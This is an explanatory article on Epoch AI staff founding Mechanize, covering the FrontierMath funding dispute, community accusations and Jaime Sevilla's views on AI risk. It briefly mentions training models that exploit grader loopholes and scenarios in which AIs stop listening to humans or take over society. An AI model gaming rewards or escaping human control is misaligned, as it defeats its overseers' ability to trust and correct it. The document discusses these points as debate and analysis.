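# Jaime Sevilla's response to Epoch AI staff leaving to found Mechanize

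## Epoch AI and the departure of the Mechanize founders

On 17 April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies where artificial intelligence is heading, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Its founders were Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch who had served as its associate director. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch. Many people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI had seen Epoch as more or less on their side, and within days some of them were accusing Besiroglu of betrayal and asking what sort of organisation Epoch was.

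Epoch collects data on AI systems, publishes forecasts, and builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Seven people founded it in 2022: Sevilla, Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Erdil and Barnett joined later. The group became known for a dataset on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, covering more than a hundred machine learning systems across the field's history. The Economist, Our World in Data and the OECD all used it.

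Epoch developed with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of the movement's members and funders prioritize risks from AI. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with roots in the movement, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, providing the new group's legal and financial structure. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, became a major funder of Epoch. When Epoch started, its founders listed Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator and one of its researchers, Tom Davidson, as an adviser.

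### How Epoch described itself

Much of the later quarrel was about whether Epoch AI had ever presented itself as a safety organisation. In its founding announcement, Epoch wrote that it "seeks to clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed", where transformative AI means systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It planned to gather two decades of data on machine learning and extrapolate the trends, and to build quantitative models, with tools from economics and statistics, that predict when advanced AI will arrive. The trends would supply numbers for the models, which would in turn help Epoch identify the trends that deserved attention.

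One could pursue that research programme without any view on whether AI is dangerous, but the founders did say whom it was for. They called timing and manner of arrival "core questions for informing AI strategy decisions by grantmakers, policy-makers, and technical researchers". In a footnote, they cited in support a post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who argues that takeoff speed (how fast AI goes from moderately to enormously capable) is highly relevant to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They also planned to work on AI governance questions where they were well placed to do so.

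On an undated team page from before the Mechanize launch, Epoch AI wrote that it hoped to serve "policymakers, scientists and institutions working to ensure positive outcomes for AI". In this wording, the users of the research are working for positive outcomes, while Epoch gives its own mission on the same page as "understanding the future of AI". By the week of the launch, Epoch described its work on its website as an effort to "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast AI's effects on the economy and society.

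None of these texts calls Epoch a safety organisation or commits it to slowing AI down or reducing any particular risk. Still, someone who knew about the funders, the advisers and that footnote had decent grounds for counting Epoch among the groups working on AI risk.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch had already lost some goodwill three months before Mechanize launched, over FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which it paid mathematicians to write. In January 2025 meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that nobody had said so publicly before 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. The FrontierMath paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until its fifth version, posted that day. Epoch had asked contributors to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep the problems out of email and shared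 online editors, but according to meemi, many of them did not know who was paying. Besiroglu apologised on Epoch's behalf. OpenAI did have access to much of the dataset, including solutions, and the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the access or the funding until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, and had told others nothing. "We own this error", Besiroglu wrote, adding that openness with contributors should have been a non-negotiable term of the deal.

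He also offered two reassurances. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch, he said, had a hold-out set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, which Epoch could use to check results for itself. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was "currently developing" such a set and had not yet verified OpenAI's claim to have scored 25%. Several commenters thought the promise was inadequate because OpenAI could use the problems to make faster progress without training on them. Researchers who can run a hard test whenever they like can score many small experimental models on it and keep whatever changes raise the score. If Epoch had kept the test to itself and graded only finished models, OpenAI would have received only a final score. One commenter called it a betrayal of trust by "an apparently x-risk focused org", referring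 to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Another guessed that the benefit of informing the world about AI progress outweighed the harm of accelerating it, but agreed that Epoch had made a mistake.

The commenters also asked whether AI companies would get a second benchmark that Epoch was then developing, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. A member of Epoch's staff guessed that it would stay private, "to the extent this is feasible for us", but said this was not a public commitment on Epoch's behalf.

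### The Mechanize launch

The complaint about FrontierMath was that the benchmark might help a lab build stronger models. Mechanize's whole business plan was to make tools for that purpose. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy".

The method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an AI system tries a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned the reward. This happens in a simulated setting called an RL environment. Environments are easy to build for games, because the rules determine who wins, but harder to build for office work. The founders wanted environments that capture everything people do in their jobs, including long tasks with no clear criterion of success, coordinating with other people, and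 changing priorities when something goes wrong or somebody interrupts. Such an environment has to simulate all of this and check automatically, many times over, whether the AI did it well.

Barnett and colleagues were betting that "the lion's share of value" from AI would come from automating ordinary labour, and not from "geniuses in a data center", meaning brilliant machine researchers. If they are right, a lack of intelligence is not what holds AI back. They said models were unreliable, handled long contexts badly, struggled to act on their own or to work with anything besides text, and could not carry out a long plan "without going off the rails". They expected practice on realistic work to fix these problems.

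The founders used total wages to estimate the size of their potential market. American workers earn around $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide around $60 trillion, a market the founders called "absurdly large". These figures include everyone's pay, so they are an upper limit on the wages automation could replace, not a forecast of what a supplier of training environments might earn. Using them does show how literally the founders meant "full automation". They expected explosive economic growth and much higher living standards to follow, and wrote that they wanted to realise this potential "as soon as possible".

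In AI safety terms, Mechanize does capabilities work, meaning that it makes AI systems able to do more, rather than safer or better understood. The launch text doesn't mention risk. Besiroglu addressed the worry that people would lose their livelihoods in comments to TechCrunch, which Dyos (2025) relayed for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. He said that wages might well rise, because people would become more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform, and that where wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the company's aim of automating every job, since complementary roles exist only as long as the automation is incomplete. The second depends on who owns the assets and what governments choose to pay out. Besiroglu also said that the immediate target was white-collar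 work, not manual labour that would need robots.

The founders list their backers as Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, and his fellow investor Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; the AI researcher Sholto Douglas; and Marcus Abramovitch. Press reports from 2025 also name Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. In the earlier LessWrong thread on FrontierMath, someone who had advised on an early version of the dataset mentioned that Friedman had funded that version.

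Barnett had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched. Erdil wrote on X that he and Besiroglu would remain at Epoch "for another month or so", Dyos reported on 23 April. Accounts differ slightly on how many people left. Three people signed the launch announcement, but Sevilla, in an essay published that June, counted Besiroglu and three other employees. The fourth person may have joined Mechanize without being a founder, but this is a guess.

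### Mechanize by late 2026

Within a year or so, Mechanize had a narrower product than it had promised at launch. It now describes its business as building RL environments and selling them "to the leading AI labs", which it does not name. It does not train models itself and plans no consumer product for the foreseeable future. It currently focuses on software engineering, but its long-term goal is still to automate all valuable work.

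Software came first because code can be graded, as The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* explains. Each environment consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader, a program that decides whether the AI did the job. The job might be to add a feature, tidy up existing code or find a bug. One engineer builds an environment in about a week and spends most of that time on the grader, which has to be fair, consistent and hard for a model to cheat. A model in training will find whatever earns the reward, so if the grader has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it.

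The company sells tests on the same principle. In May 2026 it launched GBA Eval, which gives an AI agent 24 hours to write from scratch an emulator that lets a modern computer run games for the Game Boy Advance, Nintendo's old handheld console. According to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), Mechanize justified the test by arguing that public benchmarks sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models program. Besiroglu could have made much the same case for a new benchmark at Epoch.

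On 24 April 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation from Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. The valuation includes the new money, so the three investors together bought a little under 2% of the company.

In early August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth about $1.5 billion. Some of the startup's employees would move to Google, which would also get the right to use Mechanize's technology, though not the sole right. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) says Google wanted help with programming, where many consider its agents weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The sum covered the whole arrangement, which could include licence fees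 and salaries, so it was not a purchase price or a new valuation. Google has used this structure before, including with the coding company Windsurf, and the structure avoids the antitrust review that a full takeover would bring.

Google had completed the deal by 12 September. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing a further Business Insider report, says that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists him at Google DeepMind since August and that more than a dozen Mechanize engineers are moving there too. Most of the recruits work on mid-training, a stage between a model's first broad training and its final tuning. Sina says Mechanize has lost its founding team, though Besiroglu is the only founder it names among those who moved. Guive Assadi is now chief executive, and the company expects to continue its other business.

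## What critics said about Epoch, and the replies

Most of the argument took place on X and the Effective Altruism Forum (the EA Forum), the movement's main discussion site. People there often combined several complaints, which are worth separating because proving that someone broke a promise takes different evidence from proving that they made a bad decision about AI.

### Betrayal

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, answered Besiroglu's announcement on X with "How could you?" and called him a traitor, Dyos reported. *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a more detailed criticism from Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Ngo thinks that people in AI safety are good at finding levers of power over AI, and that this consistently leads people to grab those levers as soon as possible. Tests of worrying abilities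 are one such lever, because they focus the labs' attention. In December 2024 he had warned that publishing tests of automated AI research looked very much like what someone would do to speed that research up. In his view, the people who find a lever are usually not the ones who grab it, but this time they were. He found it "particularly jarring" that evaluation researchers had used their work on public goods to go accelerationist, meaning to push AI faster.

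The main reply was that the three founders had never been on the safety side. Besiroglu told Ngo that he disputed the description of them as part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said that they discussed safety in good faith but never came across as opposed to acceleration or as strongly pro-safety. "I don't feel betrayed", Lin wrote, adding that they had been allies in one context and no longer were. Ngo then called the founders a less central example of what he was describing, but still thought they had benefited enough from the community for his post to stand.

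Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Lin and said that "they clearly communicated safety priorities online". His evidence was a January 2025 comment in which Sevilla said he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for. Sevilla, Epoch's director, did not leave, so his comment shows little about Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett.

Later in 2025, a critic on LessWrong found better evidence about Barnett's views, a 2023 comment in which he described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. In that scenario, AI takes over nearly all production within one to ten years, humans retire and keep only nominal power, the AIs' values drift, and eventually the AIs stop listening to humans. He called this outcome "very bad" and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. Barnett replied with another of his 2023 comments, in which he said that a peaceful AI takeover, with AIs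 gaining legal rights and being hired to run society, would be good. He said he had worded the first comment poorly and that his moral objection was mainly to AIs seizing power by force. People reading Barnett in 2023 could have formed either impression, but his sympathy for a world run by AIs was public well before Mechanize existed.

Barnett complained on the EA Forum that Elmore, a prominent member of the movement, had called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting a company. Chris Leong, a forum user who became one of the most persistent critics of the departure, replied that Elmore had only said what many people felt. He wouldn't use "traitor" himself, since it turns one action into a permanent trait, but he was comfortable with "a betrayal of sorts". Another commenter argued that a person betrays a community only by breaking a specific commitment to it, which someone trying to slow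 AI down could do just as easily. The commenter had seen no convincing evidence that the founders had broken one.

### Money given for AI safety

One forum user accused Barnett of taking funding from people who wanted to slow AI down and now using the results to speed it up. Barnett denied this, saying he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. He said that, as far as he knew, nothing in the grant that supported him at Epoch was about slowing AI. He also thought it absurd for a past funder's preferences to bind an employee permanently.

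Leong agreed with Barnett that the accusation misdescribed the funders. He suggested that Open Philanthropy was trying to understand trends in AI capabilities without accidentally advancing them, and the accuser corrected the post to say something closer to this. The correction supports Barnett's case only slightly, because a funder with that aim would presumably not be pleased to see grantees go into capabilities work.

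Another commenter argued that a duty to past funders could be real without lasting forever. The commenter imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, gains skills and a reputation at its expense, and then leaves directly for a logging company that pays much more. The commenter would call that lawyer something of a traitor, whether or not a contract forbade the move. Governments often restrict what departing officials may do for a while, partly to avoid even the appearance of impropriety. The commenter would still "probably acquit" Barnett, but warned against drawing a general rule from his case.

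One forum user argued that Epoch might have obligations to its earlier donors. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work up to September 2025, so in 2025 it could have been spending money donated when its people were more worried about AI. The user said that if a donor would not have funded such a long period had they known how views would shift, Epoch might owe them the unspent part, or ought to pass it to someone else. They compared this to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and should not use progressives' money to promote its new position. The user added that they did not know what Epoch had told its donors and were not accusing it of anything.

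The comparison's author acknowledged that it is weakened because Epoch's shift was smaller and the donors arguably got the forecasts and data they had paid for. Unlike a campaign group, which promotes a position, Epoch produced research that people with opposite views could use. Another commenter asked how far such a rule would extend, and whether 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, should refund its donors because it now concentrates on AI.

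Epoch's largest donor gave it more money after Mechanize launched, which suggests that the donor did not feel cheated. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $13.3 million from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and March 2025. It lists another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, but doesn't give the day. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $26 million in 2026, including one grant of $22.7 million in October. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, also gave Epoch two smaller grants that year. Leong had predicted that the departure would make it harder for Epoch to raise money, but its main funder increased its support. These grants don't show what a smaller donor understood in 2023.

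Some later posts confused Epoch's funding with Mechanize's. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, while private investors funded Mechanize. In a LessWrong exchange after Open Philanthropy had changed its name, a commenter wrote that the founders had been "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". When someone asked for a source, the commenter conceded that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded Mechanize and promised to edit the post. The commenter still guessed that the founders' Epoch salaries had paid for some early thinking about the company, but had no definite information about this.

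### What passed from Epoch to Mechanize

If Mechanize used tests or data that Epoch had built, donors' money would have helped the company much more directly. According to Dyos, one X user took the launch as "approximate confirmation" that Epoch's research was feeding frontier capability work. Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

Epoch was already developing a computer-use benchmark in January 2025, when meemi raised the FrontierMath affair. Barnett, then on Epoch's staff, guessed that the new benchmark would stay private. He added that it was separate from FrontierMath and under different constraints, and that it was too early for major public disclosures. Others in the thread suspected that OpenAI was funding this benchmark too, because the company was rumoured to be about to release a model that could operate a computer, but nobody produced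 evidence of the funding. Three months later, Barnett and colleagues listed computer use first among the skills that Mechanize's environments would cover.

Epoch did other work close to Mechanize's business. Sevilla's June 2025 essay *What is Epoch?* mentions pilot benchmarks for software engineering and for remote work. Epoch's funders page lists a 2025 project with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to build a software engineering benchmark. Software became Mechanize's first target, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*.

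At least one of Epoch's benchmark projects received money directly from an AI safety programme. Manifund, a site for charitable grants, lets chosen individuals direct some of its funds. In January 2025 one of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, awarded Epoch $200,000 to pilot an unnamed benchmark. In Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, he argued that better tests would help people forecast when AI could automate AI research, and so inform policymakers. The money was for labellers, computing costs, a software engineer and part of the researchers' salaries. He and Epoch kept the details confidential, and the grant record doesn't show whether this was the computer-use benchmark.

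Barnett denied that Mechanize planned on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier jobs "in any substantial capacity". Leong called this a useful clarification, but thought the word "meaningfully" left Barnett a lot of leeway. Barnett thought it unfair to keep treating an accusation as credible when nobody had offered evidence and he had denied it. He compared this behavior to a cult's, then acknowledged that the comparison had probably made things worse.

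The LessWrong commenter who withdrew the claim about Open Philanthropy had also searched for signs that the founders were building an automation benchmark at Epoch, and found only an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation. Epoch's remote-work pilot is closer to what the commenter was looking for, but Sevilla doesn't say in his essay who ran it or whether any of it went to Mechanize. The same commenter linked a post on X that they read as implying that Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. A sale would have been legitimate, and Epoch said that June that it might negotiate a fair price when staff wanted to make money from work done there. No published contract, price or list of assets shows that a sale took place. The overlap in subject and people is documented, but the transfer of a particular benchmark, dataset or tool is only suspected.

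The LessWrong commenter also put part of the blame on Open Philanthropy for funding an organisation that builds tests like FrontierMath, which give labs a target. After the FrontierMath dispute, Jaime Sevilla told a commenter on Manifund that Epoch planned to keep building benchmarks with OpenAI and other labs.

### Epoch's culture and whom it should hire

Epoch reposted the launch announcement on X and wished the founders well, which the person who started the main EA Forum thread read as tacit endorsement. It may have been only ordinary politeness to departing colleagues. The podcasts are more informative. A forum user who listened to three of them in a week concluded that nobody should have been surprised. In the first, Sevilla, Erdil and Besiroglu placed themselves between academics, who in their view had good models but did not take AI seriously, and the AI safety community, which they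 thought had the opposite problem. The second was a debate between Barnett and Erdil, and the listener said that towards the end it almost turned into "openly mocking and laughing" at the safety community or its traditional arguments. The listener didn't accept those arguments either, so the description probably isn't hostile.

In the third recording, with Mechanize investor Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil said they did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 or 2045. thezvi disagreed with much of what they said, but concluded that anyone with their beliefs would naturally start a company like Mechanize.

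Leong argued that a forecasting group needs people with different views to correct its biases, and needs outsiders to share information freely. Both depend on trust that the sceptics won't use what they learn to cash in on the AI boom. He said that when three people from one organisation appear to do so, funders and sources become warier of every similar group, which he called "a massive burning of the commons". He also wanted organisations to consider whom they were empowering, since employees gain skills and standing that they keep when they leave. He would accept an employee with opposite views who was diligent, honest, wise and responsible, but thought shared values mattered if someone lacked those qualities.

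One objection is that a group that picks its forecasters for their beliefs will get forecasts that reflect those beliefs. One critic of Leong's post pointed out that a Mechanize founder had put human-level AI 30 to 40 years away, a view worth having in a field where many people expected it within a few years. This critic said Epoch could either accept that employees would act on their own views or hire believers and publish biased forecasts.

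Leong suggested hiring people with any view of the risk but setting clear rules about conduct, a third option that he had ChatGPT write out and then endorsed. The comparison was with journalists, who can disagree about politics and still all refuse bribes from the people they cover. His critic objected that a contract forbidding people to start AI companies would probably be illegal, and that a social norm strong enough to stop them would put off the independent thinkers the scheme was meant to attract. I doubt the journalism comparison supports the idea, because journalists of all parties agree that bribes are wrong, whereas Epoch's staff disagreed about whether speeding up AI was wrong at all.

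Other commenters pointed out that some people expect advanced AI to take decades and still think it very dangerous, so an employer could avoid hiring accelerationists without hiring only people who expect it soon. Another worried that optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on their staying optimistic, which could bias the judgement of even honest people. Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn had earlier left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which suggests that hiring people with a range of views can lead to new safety organisations as well as companies like Mechanize.

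### The objection to Mechanize itself

Many critics would have objected to Mechanize whoever had founded it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, compared full automation "as soon as possible" to building superintelligence without a plan to align it, because nobody has a sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, the process of humans losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy and in institutions. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected automation to be a huge loss for most people and to feed runaway growth in AI's intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, partly defended the company because he wanted more specialised AI instead of general superintelligence, and Mechanize looked like a step in that direction. Marcus Abramovitch, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize, likewise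 said that "geniuses in a data center" worried him far more than economically useful AI. But Mechanize proposed to cover everything people do in their jobs, and Ngo called this one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. I think Ngo is right. thezvi thought the deeper disagreement was about timing, since practical automation mostly brings ordinary benefits if superintelligence is decades away but leaves less time to prepare if it is close.

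Mechanize's decision to start with software engineering intensified this dispute, because AI that writes software can help build better AI. Barnett told Leong he thought a self-reinforcing explosion of software progress was unlikely. Even if it were likely, he said, he would still favour faster AI because it would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harms large enough to outweigh them. Leong compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

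Mechanize later published an essay arguing that full automation is inevitable and that people should hasten it. The LessWrong critic who had found Barnett's old comment called the essay self-justification by people who had staked their careers and fortunes on the outcome. Another user replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. I think the reply better explains where the views came from, though a financial stake can still make a view harder to abandon.

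In 2025, some people on the forum wondered why anyone was so alarmed, since ambitious AI startups usually fail. Google's 2026 deal weakens that argument, although supplying a large lab with engineers and training environments is still far from automating the economy. Abramovitch, who had invested in Mechanize, defended his own part on other grounds. When a later post cited the company as an example of his talent for persuading founders to start companies, he replied that the founder was already doing it. He said that Mechanize had no trouble raising money, that his investment had replaced part of another investor's, and that the returns had let him give more to animal welfare.

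Critics who object over donors' money and Epoch's benchmarks are alleging broken commitments. Those allegations could be true even if faster AI were harmless, but proving them would require evidence of a grant condition, a promise to donors or an improper transfer of Epoch's work. No critic has produced such evidence. The complaints about Epoch's culture and about Mechanize come mainly from disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Elmore's word "traitor" sounds like an allegation of a broken commitment, but without a promise that the founders broke, it belongs with the complaints based on AI's danger.

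## Sevilla's personal statements of April 2025

Sevilla remained Epoch's director, which made him the obvious person to ask about its views. By 18 April 2025, the day after Mechanize launched, he had posted on X what he called a "full state dump" of his beliefs about AI risk. He also replied to people on the EA Forum, where some were already treating his opinions as Epoch's.

### His beliefs about AI

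Sevilla's median estimate for nearly full automation of society was 2045. He expected "very significant benefits" by 2030. His timeline was close to Besiroglu's and Erdil's.

Sevilla put the probability that AI ends up net bad for humans at 15%. This category is broader than existential risk, because AI could also leave people worse off without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. His figure for existential risk therefore can't have been above 15%, and it could have been well below.

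Sevilla was concerned about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, but not very worried about a violent AI takeover. In an undated EA Forum exchange, he explained how people might lose out even if AIs never seized power. Someone had pointed out that a retirement home has basically no power against the rest of humanity. Sevilla replied that people outside the home care about the residents and represent their interests, and that nobody knows whether powerful AIs would do the same for humans once humans are obsolete. He thought it unlikely but possible that an AI indifferent to people would outcompete one that cared about them, perhaps because the caring one would have less space to build servers. When the other person asked why it should matter whether a human or an AI takes one's place after death, he answered that he did not want to be replaced by either.

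This separates him from the founders more clearly than his forecasts do. In their podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu and Erdil seemed to thezvi "very clearly happy" to hand AIs control over almost all real resources and over the future.

Sevilla's worry about concentrated power also fits his policy views. He wanted many groups to develop AI as a general-purpose technology, and he opposed export controls (government limits on selling advanced technology abroad) and anything else that treats AI like military equipment. He thought AI goes better when society adopts it gradually and sees it as beneficial than when a small group controls it as a strategic asset.

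Sevilla doubted that alignment would happen "in a robust way", though he thought companies could have a lot of influence on AI culture in the short term. On balance he still supported faster development, so that people would benefit earlier. These views are in tension, because if nobody can reliably make AI systems pursue what people want, faster automation leaves less time to prevent the loss of human influence. In a related argument against optimists in general, a forum commenter wrote that once people's labour is worthless but their land and capital are not, the powerful have less reason to trade with them and more reason to take what they own. The commenter concluded that alignment has to be solved if AIs are going to automate the economy. Sevilla may have hoped that gradual, dispersed adoption would prevent this outcome, but he gave no argument for that in his list of beliefs.

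Sevilla said on the forum that he had changed his mind often and that it took time to communicate every update. The 2045 median and the 15% are his figures for April 2025 and may have changed since.

### His replies on the EA Forum

One forum commenter cited the X thread as a statement about Epoch's company culture. Sevilla corrected this, writing that his views differed from those of his employees and of the company, and that Epoch had "a plurality of views", which he thought important for working out what will actually happen. Epoch AI published a fuller account of its mission that June.

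Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more and events unfolded. He still wanted the work to be useful to people who disagreed with him. His examples were *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is rapidly automated, and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series predicting very powerful AI within a few years. He said both relied heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagreed with their perspectives. The examples support his claim that people with shorter timelines could use Epoch's research, but they don't show that it made the world safer, as some of his critics wanted it to.

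Another commenter pointed out that Sevilla had posted the thread that same day, and thought the lesson for the movement depended on whether he had always held these views or had adopted them after Epoch raised its money. Sevilla said his views had changed. The commenter who had cited the thread admitted confusing it with an older post.

Another forum user, Sharmake, thought Sevilla was leaving for Mechanize and wrote that he had admitted to selfish reasons for doing so. Sevilla replied that he was "NOT leaving Epoch nor joining Mechanize" and would continue as director. Sharmake apologised for the confusion, edited the comment and marked it as no longer endorsed. In the remark Sharmake had quoted, Sevilla wrote about wanting AI sooner and did not mention Mechanize.

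### What he had said in January

Sevilla had given a longer account of his views in January 2025, three months before the launch, when a LessWrong user asked how Epoch's work was supposed to make the world better. The user thought that Epoch's benchmarks and economic research would speed up AI, and complained that an Epoch podcast had discussed AI replacing workers within 5 to 10 years without hinting at any danger. Sevilla answered from what he called a personal perspective.

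He began by saying that he took AI risks seriously, the sentence Habryka later quoted. He added that getting evidence and clarity on AI and its risks was "still a large motivation" for him. But he had drifted towards scepticism over the previous two years, which he attributed to society's reaction to AI, his own part in several risk evaluations, and AI unfolding more gradually than he had expected ten years before. He was less worried about violent takeover than about concentration in AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth over the very long term.

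In the same comment, he wrote that he "selfishly" wanted AI to arrive in time to benefit his parents, his friends and himself. He would accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" for this, and favoured slightly faster development. He also said this made him very nervous, because he saw his beliefs as brittle.

Sevilla called "slowing down AI development" a mistake in the older X post that the EA Forum commenter had in mind, also from January 2025. The two January statements conflict only if taking a risk seriously means wanting to slow down. Sevilla plainly didn't think it did, since his LessWrong comment expressed both concern about risk and a wish for more speed. Habryka quoted him accurately but left out the part that makes the quotation weaker evidence that he prioritized safety. From the fuller context, thezvi concluded that Sevilla cares about safety, worries mainly about concentration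 of power, and has "substantial motivation to accelerate AI development". That reading matches the whole comment better than Habryka's excerpt does.

Sevilla's January and April statements conflict on one point. In January he said he would especially favour faster development if it happened in a "less distributed way", but in April he supported distributed development. He had named concentration as a worry just before the January remark, so he may have written the opposite of what he meant. The tone also changed, as the April list had no equivalent of January's "slightly" or its warning about brittle beliefs.

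In the January comment, Sevilla also described decisions inside Epoch, which he said he was sharing without coordinating with the other managers. Management had chosen not to talk publicly about risk or do public work on measuring it. The managers disagreed about risk themselves, thought the subject would alienate people who were sceptical of it, and considered the evidence too weak to write about. Some of the people Sevilla dealt with hoped that Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out about risk, and he told them not to expect this. He defended the podcast by saying it had discussed biological humans owning a shrinking share of the economy, an idea Epoch had studied and had moderate confidence in. He said the idea was compatible with both an AI takeover and a peaceful transition to a society dominated by AI.

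He also said Epoch was willing to publish work such as FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training, which "plausibly speed up AI development", because it thought reliable evidence would improve decisions elsewhere. Readers could therefore tell in January that Epoch did not treat avoiding acceleration as a fixed rule.

Sevilla described the staff as a mixture of people very worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it, none of them dismissive, and thought the "more charismatic and outspoken" ones leaned towards scepticism. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in the same thread that most of the staff were concerned about AI risk, though they tended to expect advanced AI later than many in the community did. If both descriptions are right, people who knew Epoch from its podcasts would have thought its staff more sceptical than they were.

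### The hundred-year wait

In April, Sevilla said he would not delay AI by 100 years to reduce the risk of it being bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He would "consider it seriously" if the delay cut the risk by a factor of 100, but waiting that long would be a huge personal sacrifice because everyone he knew would probably be dead. He added that he did not think we face this choice or are likely to.

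Waiting would remove 14 percentage points of risk if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, a factor of 15. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would leave 0.15% and remove 14.85 points, only slightly more.

For someone who cares only about people alive today, it makes no difference whether the risk after the wait is 1% or 0.15%, because nearly all of those people would die during the wait. Either way, they avoid a 15% chance of harm and give up an 85% chance of AI's benefits. They should refuse either deal if they value the benefits at more than 15/85, or about 18%, of the harm. One forum commenter objected that many of today's babies may still be alive in 100 years, and that people also care about the world their children will live in, but these points change the result only a little.

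Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live accepts either deal. If humanity has a long future, the people in it vastly outnumber those alive now, so a 14-point better chance for all of them outweighs the loss to one generation.

Sevilla's answer falls in between. Let *S* be what people alive now lose by waiting, and *F* what later generations lose if AI goes badly, with each group weighted as he thinks right. Waiting is worthwhile when the reduction in risk multiplied by *F* is larger than *S*. Since he refuses a 14-point reduction, 0.14*F* must be less than *S*, so *F* is less than about 7.1 times *S*. If he accepted a 14.85-point reduction, *F* would have to be more than about 6.7 times *S*. Hardly anyone weighs their values that precisely, and Sevilla promised only to consider the larger reduction, so he was probably thinking in rough orders of magnitude. Still, someone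 who gave future people no weight would have had no reason to treat the two reductions differently, so he seems to give them some weight, but far less than someone who counted them all equally and expected a long future.

Much of the quarrel was about whether that is acceptable. Michael, a LessWrong user who wrote a long post about distrusting people in AI safety, argued that even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would make it unjustified to speed up AI for earlier benefits, unless one gives roughly zero value to people not yet born. Nanda asked whether this assumed total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. He said he cared about humanity's future but rejected moral views on which it matters so much that "present day concerns round down to zero". One can agree with Nanda and still think that refusing a 14-point reduction goes too far.

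Sevilla had a much shorter delay in mind. He wrote that it might make a big difference to some of his older relatives whether AI-driven explosive growth came in 10 years or in 20. Most living people would still see the benefits after a 10-year delay, and those who missed out would mainly be the old and the ill. But a 10-year delay would also give far less time to reduce the risk than a longer one, and Sevilla did not say how much the risk would have to fall to justify it.

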